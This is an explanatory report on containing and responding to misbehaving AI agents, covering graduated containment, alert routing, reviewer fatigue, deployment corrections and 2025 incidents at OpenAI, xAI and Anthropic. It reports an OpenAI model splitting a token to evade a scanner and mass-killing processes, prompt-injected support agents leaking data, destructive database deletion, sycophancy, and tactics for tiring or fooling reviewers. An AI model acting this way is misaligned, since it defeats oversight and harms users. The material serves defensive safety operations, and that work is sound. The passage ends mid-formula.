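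Controls on the host machine can limit what an agent does from the start, as well as shut it down. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to keep your AI agents from going rogue* (2026) describes Microsoft Execution Containers, an early preview in which Windows runs AI-generated code in a separate environment with limited access to files and the network. If the agent goes wrong, the operator can close that environment without shutting down the rest of the computer. Any instruction the agent has already sent to a cloud service will still take effect.

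Cutting off one kind of access leaves others open, so an operator may need to cut several at once. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a single decision-making component that sends matching orders to network, identity, endpoint and data controls. Each control on its own has only some of the relevant information. A firewall records the connection but not the agent's plan, and a login system usually identifies the latest agent in a chain but not the person who first delegated the task.

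The four controls also differ in speed. Tallam puts network enforcement at under a millisecond and identity checks at tens of milliseconds, while detailed data checks can take seconds. The design fails closed by default, so an action that needs all four controls is as slow as the slowest of them. Tallam built and tested the core of the decision-making component but did not test the full design on live agents.

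### Graduated containment

*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes four levels of containment for agents that are weaker than full shutdown, and reserves emergency termination for critical violations that these levels fail to contain. Most of the researchers worked in model risk management at the bank Barclays, and many of their examples come from finance.

- Closer monitoring: the agent keeps working, while the system collects more data about it and requires human approval for high-risk decisions.
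- A halt to new planning: the agent finishes its current task but cannot set new goals or begin another round of planning until a person has reviewed it.
- Narrower tools: the system withdraws some kinds of tool or replaces them with safer versions, such as read-only access to a database.
- Isolation: the system moves the agent to a controlled environment where its tools return realistic replies but have no effect outside.

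The level depends on the violation and on the agent's score on an "Agency-Risk Index". An assessor gives the agent 0 to 3 points on each of 12 criteria, four each for autonomy, adaptability and continuity (how much the agent retains between sessions). Since the three groups count equally, the formula reduces to:

index = total points ÷ 36

An agent with 9 points for autonomy, 7 for adaptability and 5 for continuity scores 21 ÷ 36 = 0.58, which puts it in the third of four tiers. Agents in higher tiers face stricter containment for the same violation. The index measures how independently an agent can act, not the value of what it can access. A simple agent with permission to delete a customer database would get a low score, so an organisation using the scheme would have to account for that access separately.

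Some levels would also fail in foreseeable ways. Letting an agent finish its current task does not help if the task itself is the problem, as at PocketOS, where the deletion was part of an attempted fix. Restricting an agent's tools may not work if it has created subagents that keep the old permissions. Wang and colleagues recognise this risk and propose withdrawing permissions from subagents too. Isolation lets investigators watch what the agent would have done next, but, like a shutdown, it leaves a half-finished operation incomplete.

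MI9 remains a proposal, and the evidence for it comes entirely from simulation. Wang and colleagues used Google's Gemini models to invent 1,033 scenarios, write the corresponding logs and judge the results. MI9 detected 99.8% of violations, compared with 94% and 69% for two combinations of existing tools. However, it blocked only 58% of attempted violations as they happened, while the alternatives blocked 12% and 2%. The tests did not compare the four levels with one another or with immediate shutdown, so they do not show whether graduated containment reduces harm.

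Commercial products are nevertheless adopting similar steps. Mynavi News' *Microsoft、AIエージェントの危険な操作を別のAIが監視・制御* (2026) gives the example of an expenses agent that reads a planted instruction in an outside document and attempts something unrelated to its job. As the risk rises, Microsoft's system can let the agent read data but not write it, limit which resources it can reach, or require human approval for important actions. In serious cases, the system can isolate the agent's environment or stop the agent.

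### When stopping does harm

Wang and colleagues argue against immediate termination mainly because it can leave an operation half-finished. Suppose a trading agent buys shares and is about to make a second trade that protects the bank if their price falls. If a monitor stops the agent between the two trades, the bank is left without that protection. In more routine work, a support agent might be stopped after sending a refund but before recording it, and a colleague might then send the refund again.

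Engineers can make an automated shutdown safer in advance by grouping linked database changes so that either all of them take effect or none does, and by having the agent record each external action before taking it, so that whoever takes over knows what to check. The system can also let the agent reach a safe stopping point, but that gives a misbehaving agent more time to act. Cutting the agent off after a short, fixed time, even if it hasn't reached that point, keeps the risk small.

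Whether to stop at once also depends on how likely the alarm is to be right. As a rough guide, stopping immediately is better than waiting for a review when:

probability that the alarm is real × harm avoided by not waiting > cost of the interruption

Suppose one alarm in twenty is real and an interruption costs $10,000. If waiting could allow $1 million of damage, the expected saving from stopping the agent is $50,000, which exceeds the cost, so the system should stop it. If the agent can only read public documents and the possible damage is $100,000, the expected saving is only $5,000, and closer monitoring is the better choice. In practice, the possible damage is hard to estimate. PocketOS would have greatly underestimated it, because nobody there knew what the token could do.

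A pause that preserves the agent's work makes a false alarm less disruptive. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for a long-running model in limited internal use. If the monitor flags a possible attempt to bypass a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI can therefore pause a session on weaker evidence than it would need to end the task. However, this relies on the user to recognise a real problem, even though the user wants the task finished.

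Stopping a widely used service may mostly harm customers who had nothing to do with the incident. When records of an agent's actions arrive too late or out of order, the rule-checking component in *MI9* is designed to risk missing a violation rather than halting legitimate work. Wang and colleagues argue that a mistaken halt often does more harm than a missed violation. This choice is defensible when a bank can reverse the agent's actions the next morning, but much less so when the agent can delete the bank's records.

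Customers may have little warning when a provider withdraws a whole model. According to the blog post *The Government Just Told OpenAI to Slow GPT-5.6 Down*, people had built Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 into their workflows and had sessions running when a government directive took it offline. Deployers can prepare by keeping a second model or a human team ready to take over the most urgent work. Providers can also slow down, or throttle, a service without closing it. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would require AI companies to maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their models, according to a page from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Throttling reduces the number of actions an agent can take while people investigate, but a single destructive command can still get through.

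## How automated alerts reach people

Throttling an agent helps only if somebody uses the extra time to investigate. In September 2026, an OpenAI training run continued for more than two hours after a monitor raised an alert. An alert passes through several steps before a person decides how to respond, and it can stall at any of them.

The online shop's support agent from the earlier example has read an instruction planted in a ticket and is about to email a customer's account details to an outside address.

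1. A monitor flags the session because the address does not belong to the customer.
2. Software takes a provisional action, meaning one that a person can undo. Here it holds the email and pauses the session.
3. Software scores the alert for severity and confidence, then groups it with related ones. If the attacker planted the same line in 40 tickets, 40 alerts become one case.
4. If the case is urgent, software pages the on-call engineer, which means sending an alarm that the engineer must acknowledge. Otherwise it opens a ticket for someone to read in working hours.
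5. The engineer confirms the provisional action, reverses it or escalates the case to someone with more authority.

Some platforms let the reviewer change the action as well. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand control to a person, who edits the details or adds context before the action runs. At the shop, the engineer could correct the address and send the reply to the customer.

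Some blocked actions don't need to start this sequence. Claude Code has an "auto mode" in which a classifier reviews risky tool calls in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a blocked call goes back to the agent with an instruction to find a safer route, and a person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. These thresholds keep routine blocks out of the queue and catch an agent that keeps attempting blocked actions, but they miss one whose second attempt gets past the classifier.

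The alert also has to arrive where someone will see it. SC Media warns that a separate monitoring system for agents becomes "a second console nobody watches". It advises companies to send agent alerts to the tools their security analysts already use.

### What the alert must carry

An engineer who wakes to a page at 3 a.m. knows nothing about the session, so the alert needs to supply:

- The action taken: what the software has already blocked or paused, and how to undo it.
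- The triggering evidence: in the shop's case, the planted line and the outgoing email side by side, with the monitor's confidence.
- The affected accounts and tools: whose data is involved, which credentials the agent holds and who gave it the task.
- What is still running: other sessions, subagents and scripts that the pause did not reach.
- The deadline for a decision, and what will happen if nobody makes one.

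*An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record for findings by AI agents that assist security teams at financial firms. In one example, an agent reports that someone is probably impersonating a client to request a transfer of €184,000. The record gives the severity as medium and the confidence as 0.71, lists the agent's tool calls, and recommends holding the payment. It also links to the email and to a profile of the client's usual language. Where possible, records link to sensitive evidence to avoid spreading copies of it. The record has no dedicated field for a decision deadline or for what is still running, so an operator would have to add both.

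Tracing the affected accounts can be slow when one agent has delegated work to another. SC Media suggests testing whether the company can take any credential in active use and trace the chain from the acting agent back to a person within two minutes. If it cannot, responders may suspend the wrong identity.

The evidence shown to a reviewer should describe a command's effects as well as the command itself. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the general point that judging an action may require information from outside it.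 In one such case, Anthropic gives its classifier the current state of a code repository before a command that could discard unsaved work. A human reviewer needs the same information, because the command is harmless if there is no unsaved work.

The agent should not write the alert. Google DeepMind researchers cited in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* expect attacks that show reviewers a harmless-looking summary. Anthropic removes the agent's messages from the text its classifier reads, so the agent cannot use them to justify its action. Building the alert directly from the log of tool calls similarly protects human reviewers.

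### Ten thousand false alarms

Most alerts about rare events are false, even when the detector is accurate. Suppose a service handles 10 million sessions a day and 10 of them are harmful. Its monitor detects 95% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It therefore raises 9.5 true alarms a day on average and about 10,000 false ones:

share of alarms that are true = true alarms ÷ (true alarms + false alarms) = 9.5 ÷ 10,009.5 ≈ 0.1%

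At 10 minutes each, the alarms would take 1,668 hours a day to review, which would require more than 200 people working eight-hour shifts. A second check that keeps 95% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones leaves about 109 alarms a day, of which 8% are true, and reviewing them takes 18 hours.

The 1% is optimistic, because the second check receives only harmless sessions that the first has already flagged. In Anthropic's measurements of its two-stage auto-mode classifier, the second stage reduced the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, so it kept about 5% of the false alarms. It also increased the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%, so it kept about 89% of the true alarms. These figures are for single actions, and the test included only 52 dangerous ones, but applying the same ratios to the example gives a much longer queue.

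| Per day | First check alone | With second check, assumed rates | With second check, Anthropic's ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 9.5 | 9.0 | 8.4 |
| False alarms | 10,000 | 100 | 471 |
| Share true | 0.1% | 8% | 2% |
| Review time | 1,668 hours | 18 hours | 80 hours |

Raising the first check's detection rate from 95% to 99% would find 0.4 more harmful sessions a day, while halving its false-alarm rate would remove 5,000 alarms. Even with the assumed second check, finding each harmful session takes two hours of review. That time is easier to justify for a deleted database than for a rude reply, so an operator should set a separate threshold for each kind of harm.

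Staffing depends on how long alerts wait as well as on the total hours of review. Eighteen hours of work spread over a day would keep one reviewer busy about three quarters of the time. If alerts arrive at random and each takes exactly 10 minutes to review, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 16 minutes before review starts. With two reviewers on duty, the average wait falls below two minutes. Keeping even one person on duty around the clock takes more than four full-time staff (168 hours a week ÷ 40), not counting holidays. A smaller team can review severe alerts first, but other alerts then wait longer.

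Operators can also let software dismiss some alarms. *Beyond Autonomy* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a business software platform where a second AI model reviews an agent's proposed changes and raises false alarms 5–8% of the time. Another AI component resolves about 70% of those false alarms without involving a person. That component could also dismiss a real alarm, so staff need to check a sample of the alarms it dismisses.

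### Continue, pause or terminate

While an alert waits for a person, the agent can continue, pause or terminate.

| State | If the alarm is false | If the alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Nobody is interrupted | Harm goes on until someone decides |
| Pause | The task finishes late, with its work intact | The agent takes no new steps, but scripts it started may still run |
| Terminate | The task may lose unsaved work | The agent cannot resume, though its earlier actions stand |

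Whether an agent should continue or pause after an alert depends mainly on whether its actions can be reversed. An agent drafting documents can continue while a reviewer reads the alert, since the reviewer can discard the drafts, but an agent about to send money should pause. Confidence in the alert matters more when choosing between pausing and terminating, because pausing is less disruptive than terminating if the alarm is false. Severity determines how soon a person must review the alert and how senior that person should be.

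Fatouros and colleagues combine these factors, together with the type of action, in a three-tier approval scheme:

- Tier 1 covers reversible routine work, such as looking up a suspicious address. The agent proceeds without approval.
- Tier 2 covers medium-impact actions, reversible containment and cases where the agent's confidence is in doubt. An analyst must countersign.
- Tier 3 covers actions that are severe, hard to reverse, legally binding or likely to affect customers. A named person must approve and record a reason.

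The suspicious €184,000 transfer falls into Tier 2 because its severity is medium and the confidence is only 0.71. The workflow pauses until an analyst countersigns. If the agent had recommended closing the client's account, the decision would have fallen into Tier 3 because it would affect a customer.

The waiting state is "continue" for Tier 1 and "pause" for the other two tiers. The scheme has no rule for when to terminate an agent. Read strictly, it could delay an emergency stop, because it puts containment with side effects in Tier 3, and shutting down a customer service agent has many side effects. A company could solve this by having the named person approve a narrow rule in advance, such as one that lets software terminate any agent that starts deleting customer records in bulk.

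Another weakness is that an AI agent assigns the tiers. If planted text misled that agent into labelling a payment as routine, no analyst would see the payment. In Pan and Hou's system, the agent doing the work can raise the level of review but cannot lower it. They still estimate that about 3.4% of tasks start at the wrong level. Fatouros and colleagues set a target for routing accuracy but have not yet tested their design.

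### When nobody answers

Published designs differ in what the software does when nobody responds to an alert. In Tallam's architecture, a pause can have a time limit, after which the agent resumes. A "deferred" action also has a deadline, but when it passes, the software evaluates the action again and often pauses or escalates it. Pan and Hou's platform keeps a risky action in a "pending approval" state until a person confirms it, even if the system restarts. When Claude Code runs without a user interface and reaches its limit of blocked actions, it terminates because there is nobody to ask.

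An operator that has not chosen among these options is using whatever default its supplier built in. It cannot leave the choice until an alert arrives, because the people with authority to make it are the ones not answering. If the agent resumes when nobody answers, an attacker can exploit this by acting at night or keeping the reviewers busy.

Stopping is often the safer default, but it was not for the bank whose agent had made only the first of two linked trades. A pause can also amount to a refusal. If a held payment must clear by 17:00 and nobody reads the alert until 17:05, it is too late to approve it. The deadline for responding to an alert therefore has to fall before waiting causes harm.

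For the shop's support agent, the rule might give the on-call engineer five minutes to acknowledge the page and a deputy another ten. If neither did, software would discard the email, close the session and pass the customer's question to the human support team. The customer would wait longer for an answer, but the account details would stay private.

### OpenAI's pause-and-ask monitor

OpenAI's July 2026 account describes a system that sends the decision to the user. The account concerns a model that was trained to work alone for very long periods and that only OpenAI's staff used. The model sometimes worked around restrictions. When a scanner blocked an authentication token, the model split the token into two fragments and rebuilt it at run time, so the whole string never reached the scanner.

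OpenAI withdrew access and added safeguards, including the trajectory monitor, which can pause a session. The user can then inspect the model's actions before deciding whether to continue.

To test the safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and that everything they missed was low in severity, but it gives no counts or false-alarm rate. The model may not have attempted the same misbehaviour in each replay, because its behaviour varies between runs and OpenAI could not reconstruct the original conditions perfectly. The test also used only known failures, so it gives little information about how the safeguards would handle new ones.

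One of the misses suggests that OpenAI's severity ratings are lenient. When its shell commands stopped responding, the model tried to kill every process it had permission to kill in its environment. The command timed out and had no effect, but on a system that was responding normally, it could have destroyed any work in progress.

OpenAI then restored limited access and kept tuning the monitor to reduce unnecessary interruptions. It says it has observed no serious circumvention since, although it might not have observed any that the monitor missed.

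The user may be the wrong person to ask about an alert, because users want the task finished and an alert delays it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that agent products expect users to pursue their own goals and supervise the agent at the same time. Anthropic tested how well people supervise in an experiment described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring, and in each session it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

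Anthropic replaces the user with a classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The company was testing its own product, and the testers may have been less careful than usual because none of their own data was at risk. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Asking the user can also make sense. An alarm that pauses a session is rarer than a routine permission prompt, and people may take it more seriously. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests, though some of those rejections presumably concern taste rather than safety. Users also know what they asked for. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, its classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. The user could confirm or deny that in seconds.

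An operator could therefore ask the user whether they authorised the action and ask someone with no stake in the task whether it should continue. OpenAI's account describes only the user's decision and gives no figure for how often users let a flagged session continue.

### Alert fatigue

People also get worse at reviewing prompts as they see more of them. In Anthropic's experiment, testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, though that alone is weak evidence of carelessness because most prompts are for harmless commands. But 62% of users have at some point bypassed the prompts or told Claude Code to stop showing them for shell commands.

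Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. This is a problem for systems that use past approvals to determine which actions no longer need approval, because people may have given those approvals out of habit.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested people who do not work in software. A group of 34 supervised a simulated assistant, allowing or denying each of its 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. They approved those seven actions 40% of the time. Twelve of the 34 let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to touch. The group still did much better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because over a third of the prompts should have been refused, which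 gave people a reason to stay alert.

Yan also tried to reduce the number of prompts. Another 35 people set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They received about 11 prompts instead of 18, but blocked fewer of the unrequested actions than the group that answered every prompt. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked about an unrequested action, they approved it two thirds of the time. Yan assigned some later recruits only to this group, so the comparison is not fully random.

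These studies concern people approving an agent's actions as it works. On-call staff may do better because they have training and a duty to investigate, although they also face long runs of false alarms. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* summarises Anthropic's data on deployed agents, which suggest that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often, so experience does not seem to simply make people passive.

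*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated how fatigue affects a reviewer's decisions. In one version, the reviewer judges the first 25 cases perfectly, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further case, down to a minimum of 20%. On a deliberately difficult set of 125 agent actions, sending every action to this reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only 64% of the actions reduced that to 42%, because the reviewer was less tired when the dangerous ones arrived. The result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which Turan has not fitted to data from real people.

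The same curve shows how fatigue could affect the review of the 109 daily alerts in the earlier example. Two reviewers with about 54 cases each would need nine-hour shifts and would recognise only about 84% of the true alarms. Three reviewers with 36 cases each would finish in six hours and recognise about 96%. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers for similar reasons, and training them to recognise signs of their own fatigue.

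An attacker can deliberately tire reviewers by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, 50 harmless actions gave the malicious one a 40% chance of approval when the system sent 88% of routine actions for review. When it sent only 26%, the attack failed until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions.

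## What operations teams do in the first minutes and hours

Suppose the monitor on the online shop's support agent holds an outgoing email at 02:10 and pages the on-call engineer. She acknowledges the page, which stops the software from paging her deputy, and opens the session. She finds the planted instruction in the ticket, so the alarm is real. The held email can do no harm, but she does not know whether other sessions have already sent similar emails, what else the agent could reach, or whether she is allowed to shut it down.

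### Naming a lead and joining three kinds of team

Someone has to take charge, and at 02:10 it may have to be her. Companies usually call this person the incident lead or incident commander. Microsoft writes in its guidance on AI incidents that the lead pulls together advice from specialists and need not be the deepest technical expert. Once more people are awake, it helps to have different people lead the response and investigate the problem, because an engineer reading logs line by line may not notice that nobody has warned the customer service desk.

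The specialists come from three kinds of team. Reliability engineers keep services running and often respond to a fault by undoing the latest change. Security staff assume that an adversary may be present, so they revoke credentials and preserve traces. Trust-and-safety staff handle harmful content and abusive users, and have practice judging how a reply might affect the person reading it.

Responders' habits can conflict. At the shop, a reliability engineer might restart the agent before a security analyst has copied its memory. A trust-and-safety specialist might close the attacker's account at once, which would alert the attacker. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) points out that it is sometimes worth leaving an intruder unaware for a while to learn how to keep them out. The lead has to decide the order of these steps. Here, shutting the attacker out is a fairly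 easy choice because customers' data is at risk and the shop would gain little by watching.

In *When the Playbook Breaks*, Deloitte Italy consultants Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2026) count at least four owners for an AI incident: the security operations centre, the AI platform team, the application owner, and the privacy or legal office. They warn that without clear roles nobody responds. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving most of the process to a security operations centre, which typically works around the clock, though they accept that trust-and-safety staff could do much of it.

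Combining the teams also exposes more people to disturbing material. An engineer used to reading server logs may spend a long incident reading abusive or violent output. Microsoft recommends scheduled breaks and structured handovers, and suggests borrowing methods from content moderators.

### Severity, spread and containment

Severity determines how many people the lead wakes. Meghnagi and colleagues describe a method from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance. It rates five kinds of impact from 1 (low) to 4 (critical) and takes the highest rating as the result:

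severity = highest of (AI function, data, availability, reputation and finance, repair effort)

The shop might score 2 for function, 3 for data, 1 for availability, 2 for reputation and finance, and 1 for repair effort. Its severity would then be 3, the highest of these scores. An average would give 1.8, which would understate the data leak.

Even with a score, staff must use much judgement. Microsoft compares a model that gives wrong medical information with one that gets trivia wrong, and says the severity depends on who relies on the answer. It also warns that older classification schemes cover confidentiality, integrity and availability but have no category for a model that produces dangerous instructions. Staff then file such cases under "other", and the company cannot easily see a pattern.

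The engineer has to judge the spread by checking both what the attacker did with the hijacked session and what the session could have reached. If the agent's credential opens only the account attached to each ticket, 40 poisoned tickets put at most 40 accounts at risk. If it opens any account, every customer is potentially affected until the engineer can rule that out from the logs.

She searches the logs and finds that two earlier sessions sent emails that the monitor missed. Pausing one session is not enough, so she disables the email tool for every session. The agent can still look up orders and draft replies, which staff will send by hand. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend building in advance a way for staff to revoke one connection in minutes without redeploying the whole application.

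Microsoft advises containing the harm first and investigating in parallel. The operations team can therefore turn off the tool before working out why the monitor missed two emails.

### Choosing a correction

Microsoft divides repair into three stages. In the first hour, staff reduce active harm by blocking known bad inputs, adding filters or restricting access. Over the next 24 hours, they look for related cases and widen the protection, mostly with automation because there may be thousands of cases. The lasting repair, such as a retrained classifier or a changed model, can take longer. At the shop, staff would disable the email tool in the first stage and search all tickets for reworded versions of the attack in the second. The lasting repair is a rule that lets the agent email only the address on the customer's account.

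A provider has more options than the shop. O'Brien and colleagues list "deployment corrections" that a provider can apply to a model already in use, ranging from limits on particular users to full withdrawal. They wrote about catastrophic risks from the most capable models, but most of the corrections also suit ordinary incidents. They give speeds for only a few, so the speeds in the table below are rough estimates for a provider that has already built the control. Rollback has its own row because providers often rely on it.

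| Correction | Usual speed | Side effects | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block some users, or admit only an approved list | Minutes | Mistaken bans; an approved list shuts out everyone else | The attacker opens a new account or takes over an approved one |
| Limit the rate of requests or the number of users | Minutes | Slower service for heavy users | A single request can do the harm |
| Filter outputs | Minutes for a simple rule, days for a new classifier | Some refusals of harmless requests | Attackers disguise the content |
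| Restrict features, such as tools, autonomy, fine-tuning or the length of text the model can handle | Minutes to hours | Applications that need the feature break | The harm does not depend on the feature |
| Prohibit high-stakes uses | Hours to days | Customers lose a tool they may depend on | The provider does not know how customers use the model |
| Roll back to an earlier version | Minutes for a setting, up to a day or more for a large model | Users lose improvements; applications tuned to the new version may work less well | The earlier version has the same fault |
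| Retrain the model to remove a capability | Days to months | Unrelated behaviour may change | The capability remains and a new prompt brings it out |
| Withdraw the model | Minutes to hours | Every application built on it may stop | Copies exist outside the provider's control |

A provider can stop customers from fine-tuning a model (that is, training it further for a particular task) without changing the basic service. Reducing the length of text a model can handle makes it less able to use earlier information, but also invalidates any prompt over the new limit. O'Brien and colleagues note that training on human feedback steers a model away from dangerous outputs without removing its ability to produce them.

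A provider can combine corrections. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a provider raises its limit on hourly prompts, and users take advantage of the change to run a destabilisation campaign with agents. The provider restores the limit but exempts approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services. In another scenario, attackers get past a model's filters faster than the provider can repair them. The provider considers keeping its approved customers connected, but withdraws the model for everyone because it concludes that attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

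If a provider has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or a thief has copied them, the provider can withdraw its own service but cannot stop the copies from running. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could help because most large deployments run in their data centres. A cloud company could shut down a harmful deployment even when the model's developer could not, but it would have no control over a small copy on a private machine.

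The list dates from 2023, and its limits on tools and autonomy mostly apply to a whole model or class of uses. Later designs, including the graduated levels in MI9 and the revocable connections that Meghnagi and colleagues recommend, restrict one agent at a time, so acting on a doubtful alarm causes much less disruption.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) deals only with catastrophic loss of control and proposes different responses for different causes. For accidents, such as several AI systems interacting too quickly for people to intervene, it proposes automatic circuit-breakers. Cutting the link between the systems stops the interaction, and staff can reset the circuit-breaker quickly. An AI system that works against its operators may look for another route after each cut. For that case, Gruetzemacher proposes escalating measures authorised by people, and says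 responders must remove the threat before they relax containment. The framework is untested, but this last point also applies to the shop, which should keep the email tool off while poisoned tickets are still in the queue.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on consultations with more than 20 people from industry, government and research. It ranks incident response frameworks and playbooks third for cost-effectiveness among AI security priorities, but not among the ten most important. Some of the paper's authors work for companies that sell AI security services.

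### Watching the repair and briefing compliance staff

Microsoft continues monitoring under varied conditions after each stage of repair, because an AI system may pass a single test by luck. The time needed depends on traffic. In the earlier example of a one-in-1,000 fault, a service with 10,000 sessions a day would complete the 3,000 clean runs in about seven hours, while one with 500 a day would need six days. This calculation assumes that the monitor would catch every recurrence and that traffic stays similar, so it is of little use when an attacker may only have paused.

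Meghnagi and colleagues warn that a repair such as a stricter prompt or guardrail may also change behaviour in areas that seem unrelated. The shop's address rule, for example, might block replies to customers who write from a work address. The engineer should therefore track how many legitimate emails the rule holds as well as how many attacks it stops.

Compliance staff need a briefing while this work continues, because legal deadlines may already be running. The lead can start by writing one page on when the fault began, when the shop noticed it, which customers are affected, which tools are now disabled and which records engineers must leave untouched. Microsoft advises responders to distinguish what they know from what they suspect. At 02:40, the engineer knows two emails went out. She may suspect the attacker has read them, but if the briefing presents this as fact, a lawyer may repeat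 it to a regulator.

### Three product incidents of 2025

The companies' own accounts of three incidents in 2025, all affecting products that the public was using, include enough dates to compare this sequence with what happened in practice.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, staff had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation, to reduce the harm quickly.

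OpenAI began a full rollback to the earlier model on Monday. It took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), free users got the old version first and paying users were due to get it later on 29 April. The prompt change was a partial fix that OpenAI could make in the meantime.

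Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to users who mention it on the social network X. At about 23:00 Pacific time on 7 July, an update to the surrounding software added old instructions to Grok's prompt, directing it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and not to fear offending people. Grok began posting antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. According to xAI's account, reproduced on the page *Groks instructies*, staff noticed the responses on the morning of 8 July and immediately began to investigate. They disabled Grok's replies at about 15:13.

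Even if staff noticed the problem only at noon, Grok kept replying for more than three hours while they investigated. Microsoft advises containing an incident first. By experimenting with the instructions, staff found three lines that produced the behaviour. They then deleted the added instructions and simulated the posts that had triggered the worst replies. xAI did not publish the time of the full repair. It apologised late on Friday 11 July, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported that Grok was already active again.

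Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers three overlapping bugs that degraded Claude's answers:

- Routing: from 5 August, the service sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how the service shared out traffic made it worse, and it reached 16% in the worst hour two days later.
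- Corrupted output: on 25 August, a misconfiguration began to put stray Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers and obvious errors into code.
- Word selection: on 25 or 26 August (the post-mortem gives both dates), new code exposed a fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs into machine instructions. Claude could then lose the most probable next word from its list of choices.

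Engineers exposed the word-selection bug in August 2025 when they removed a workaround they had added in December 2024 for a related fault. They thought they had fixed the cause of that fault, but the workaround had also been hiding the compiler problem. Anthropic eventually rolled back the new code for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it could not reproduce the bug there. Rollback is useful in such cases because teams can do it without fully understanding the fault.

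| Incident | Onset | Detection | First mitigation | Full repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sycophantic update | 24 April | By 27 April | Late on 27 April, prompt change | About 29 April, rollback |
| xAI, Grok posts | 7 July, about 23:00 | Morning of 8 July | 8 July, about 15:13, replies disabled | Time not published |
| Anthropic, routing | 5 August | User reports from early August; investigation in late August | 4 September, corrected routing | 16 September on Anthropic's own platform, 18 September on Amazon Bedrock |
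| Anthropic, corrupted output | 25 August | By 2 September | 2 September, rollback | 2 September |
| Anthropic, word selection | 25 or 26 August | By 4 September | 4 September, rollback for Haiku 3.5 | 12 September for Opus 3; no date for Sonnet 4 |

xAI first mitigated its incident about 16 hours after onset, OpenAI after more than three days, and Anthropic, for its routing bug, after 30 days. OpenAI acted on the day its staff became convinced there was a problem, so most of its delay came before then. On 9 September, Anthropic's status page entry *Model output quality* (2025) described the routing bug as resolved, but according to the post-mortem, the repair was completed a week later.

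### Why alarms built for outages miss these faults

An outage alarm checks whether servers respond, how quickly, and how many errors they return. In these incidents, the services kept responding. Meghnagi and colleagues make the same point about attacks, noting that a chatbot that reveals another customer's data still returns the code for a successful request.

OpenAI's measurements favoured the faulty model. The update included a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes this helped weaken the signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. People in a small trial seemed to like the updated model, as people often like agreeable answers. The pre-launch tests also looked good, but none measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it.

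At Anthropic, benchmark scores did not show the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Routing was "sticky", so users who reached the wrong server tended to return to it, while others noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users who made requests in this period had at least one message misrouted.

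User complaints are a more general alarm, but a weak one when a fault affects few requests. Suppose users complain about 1% of good answers and 10% of bad ones:

complaint rate = (share of good answers × 1%) + (share of bad answers × 10%)

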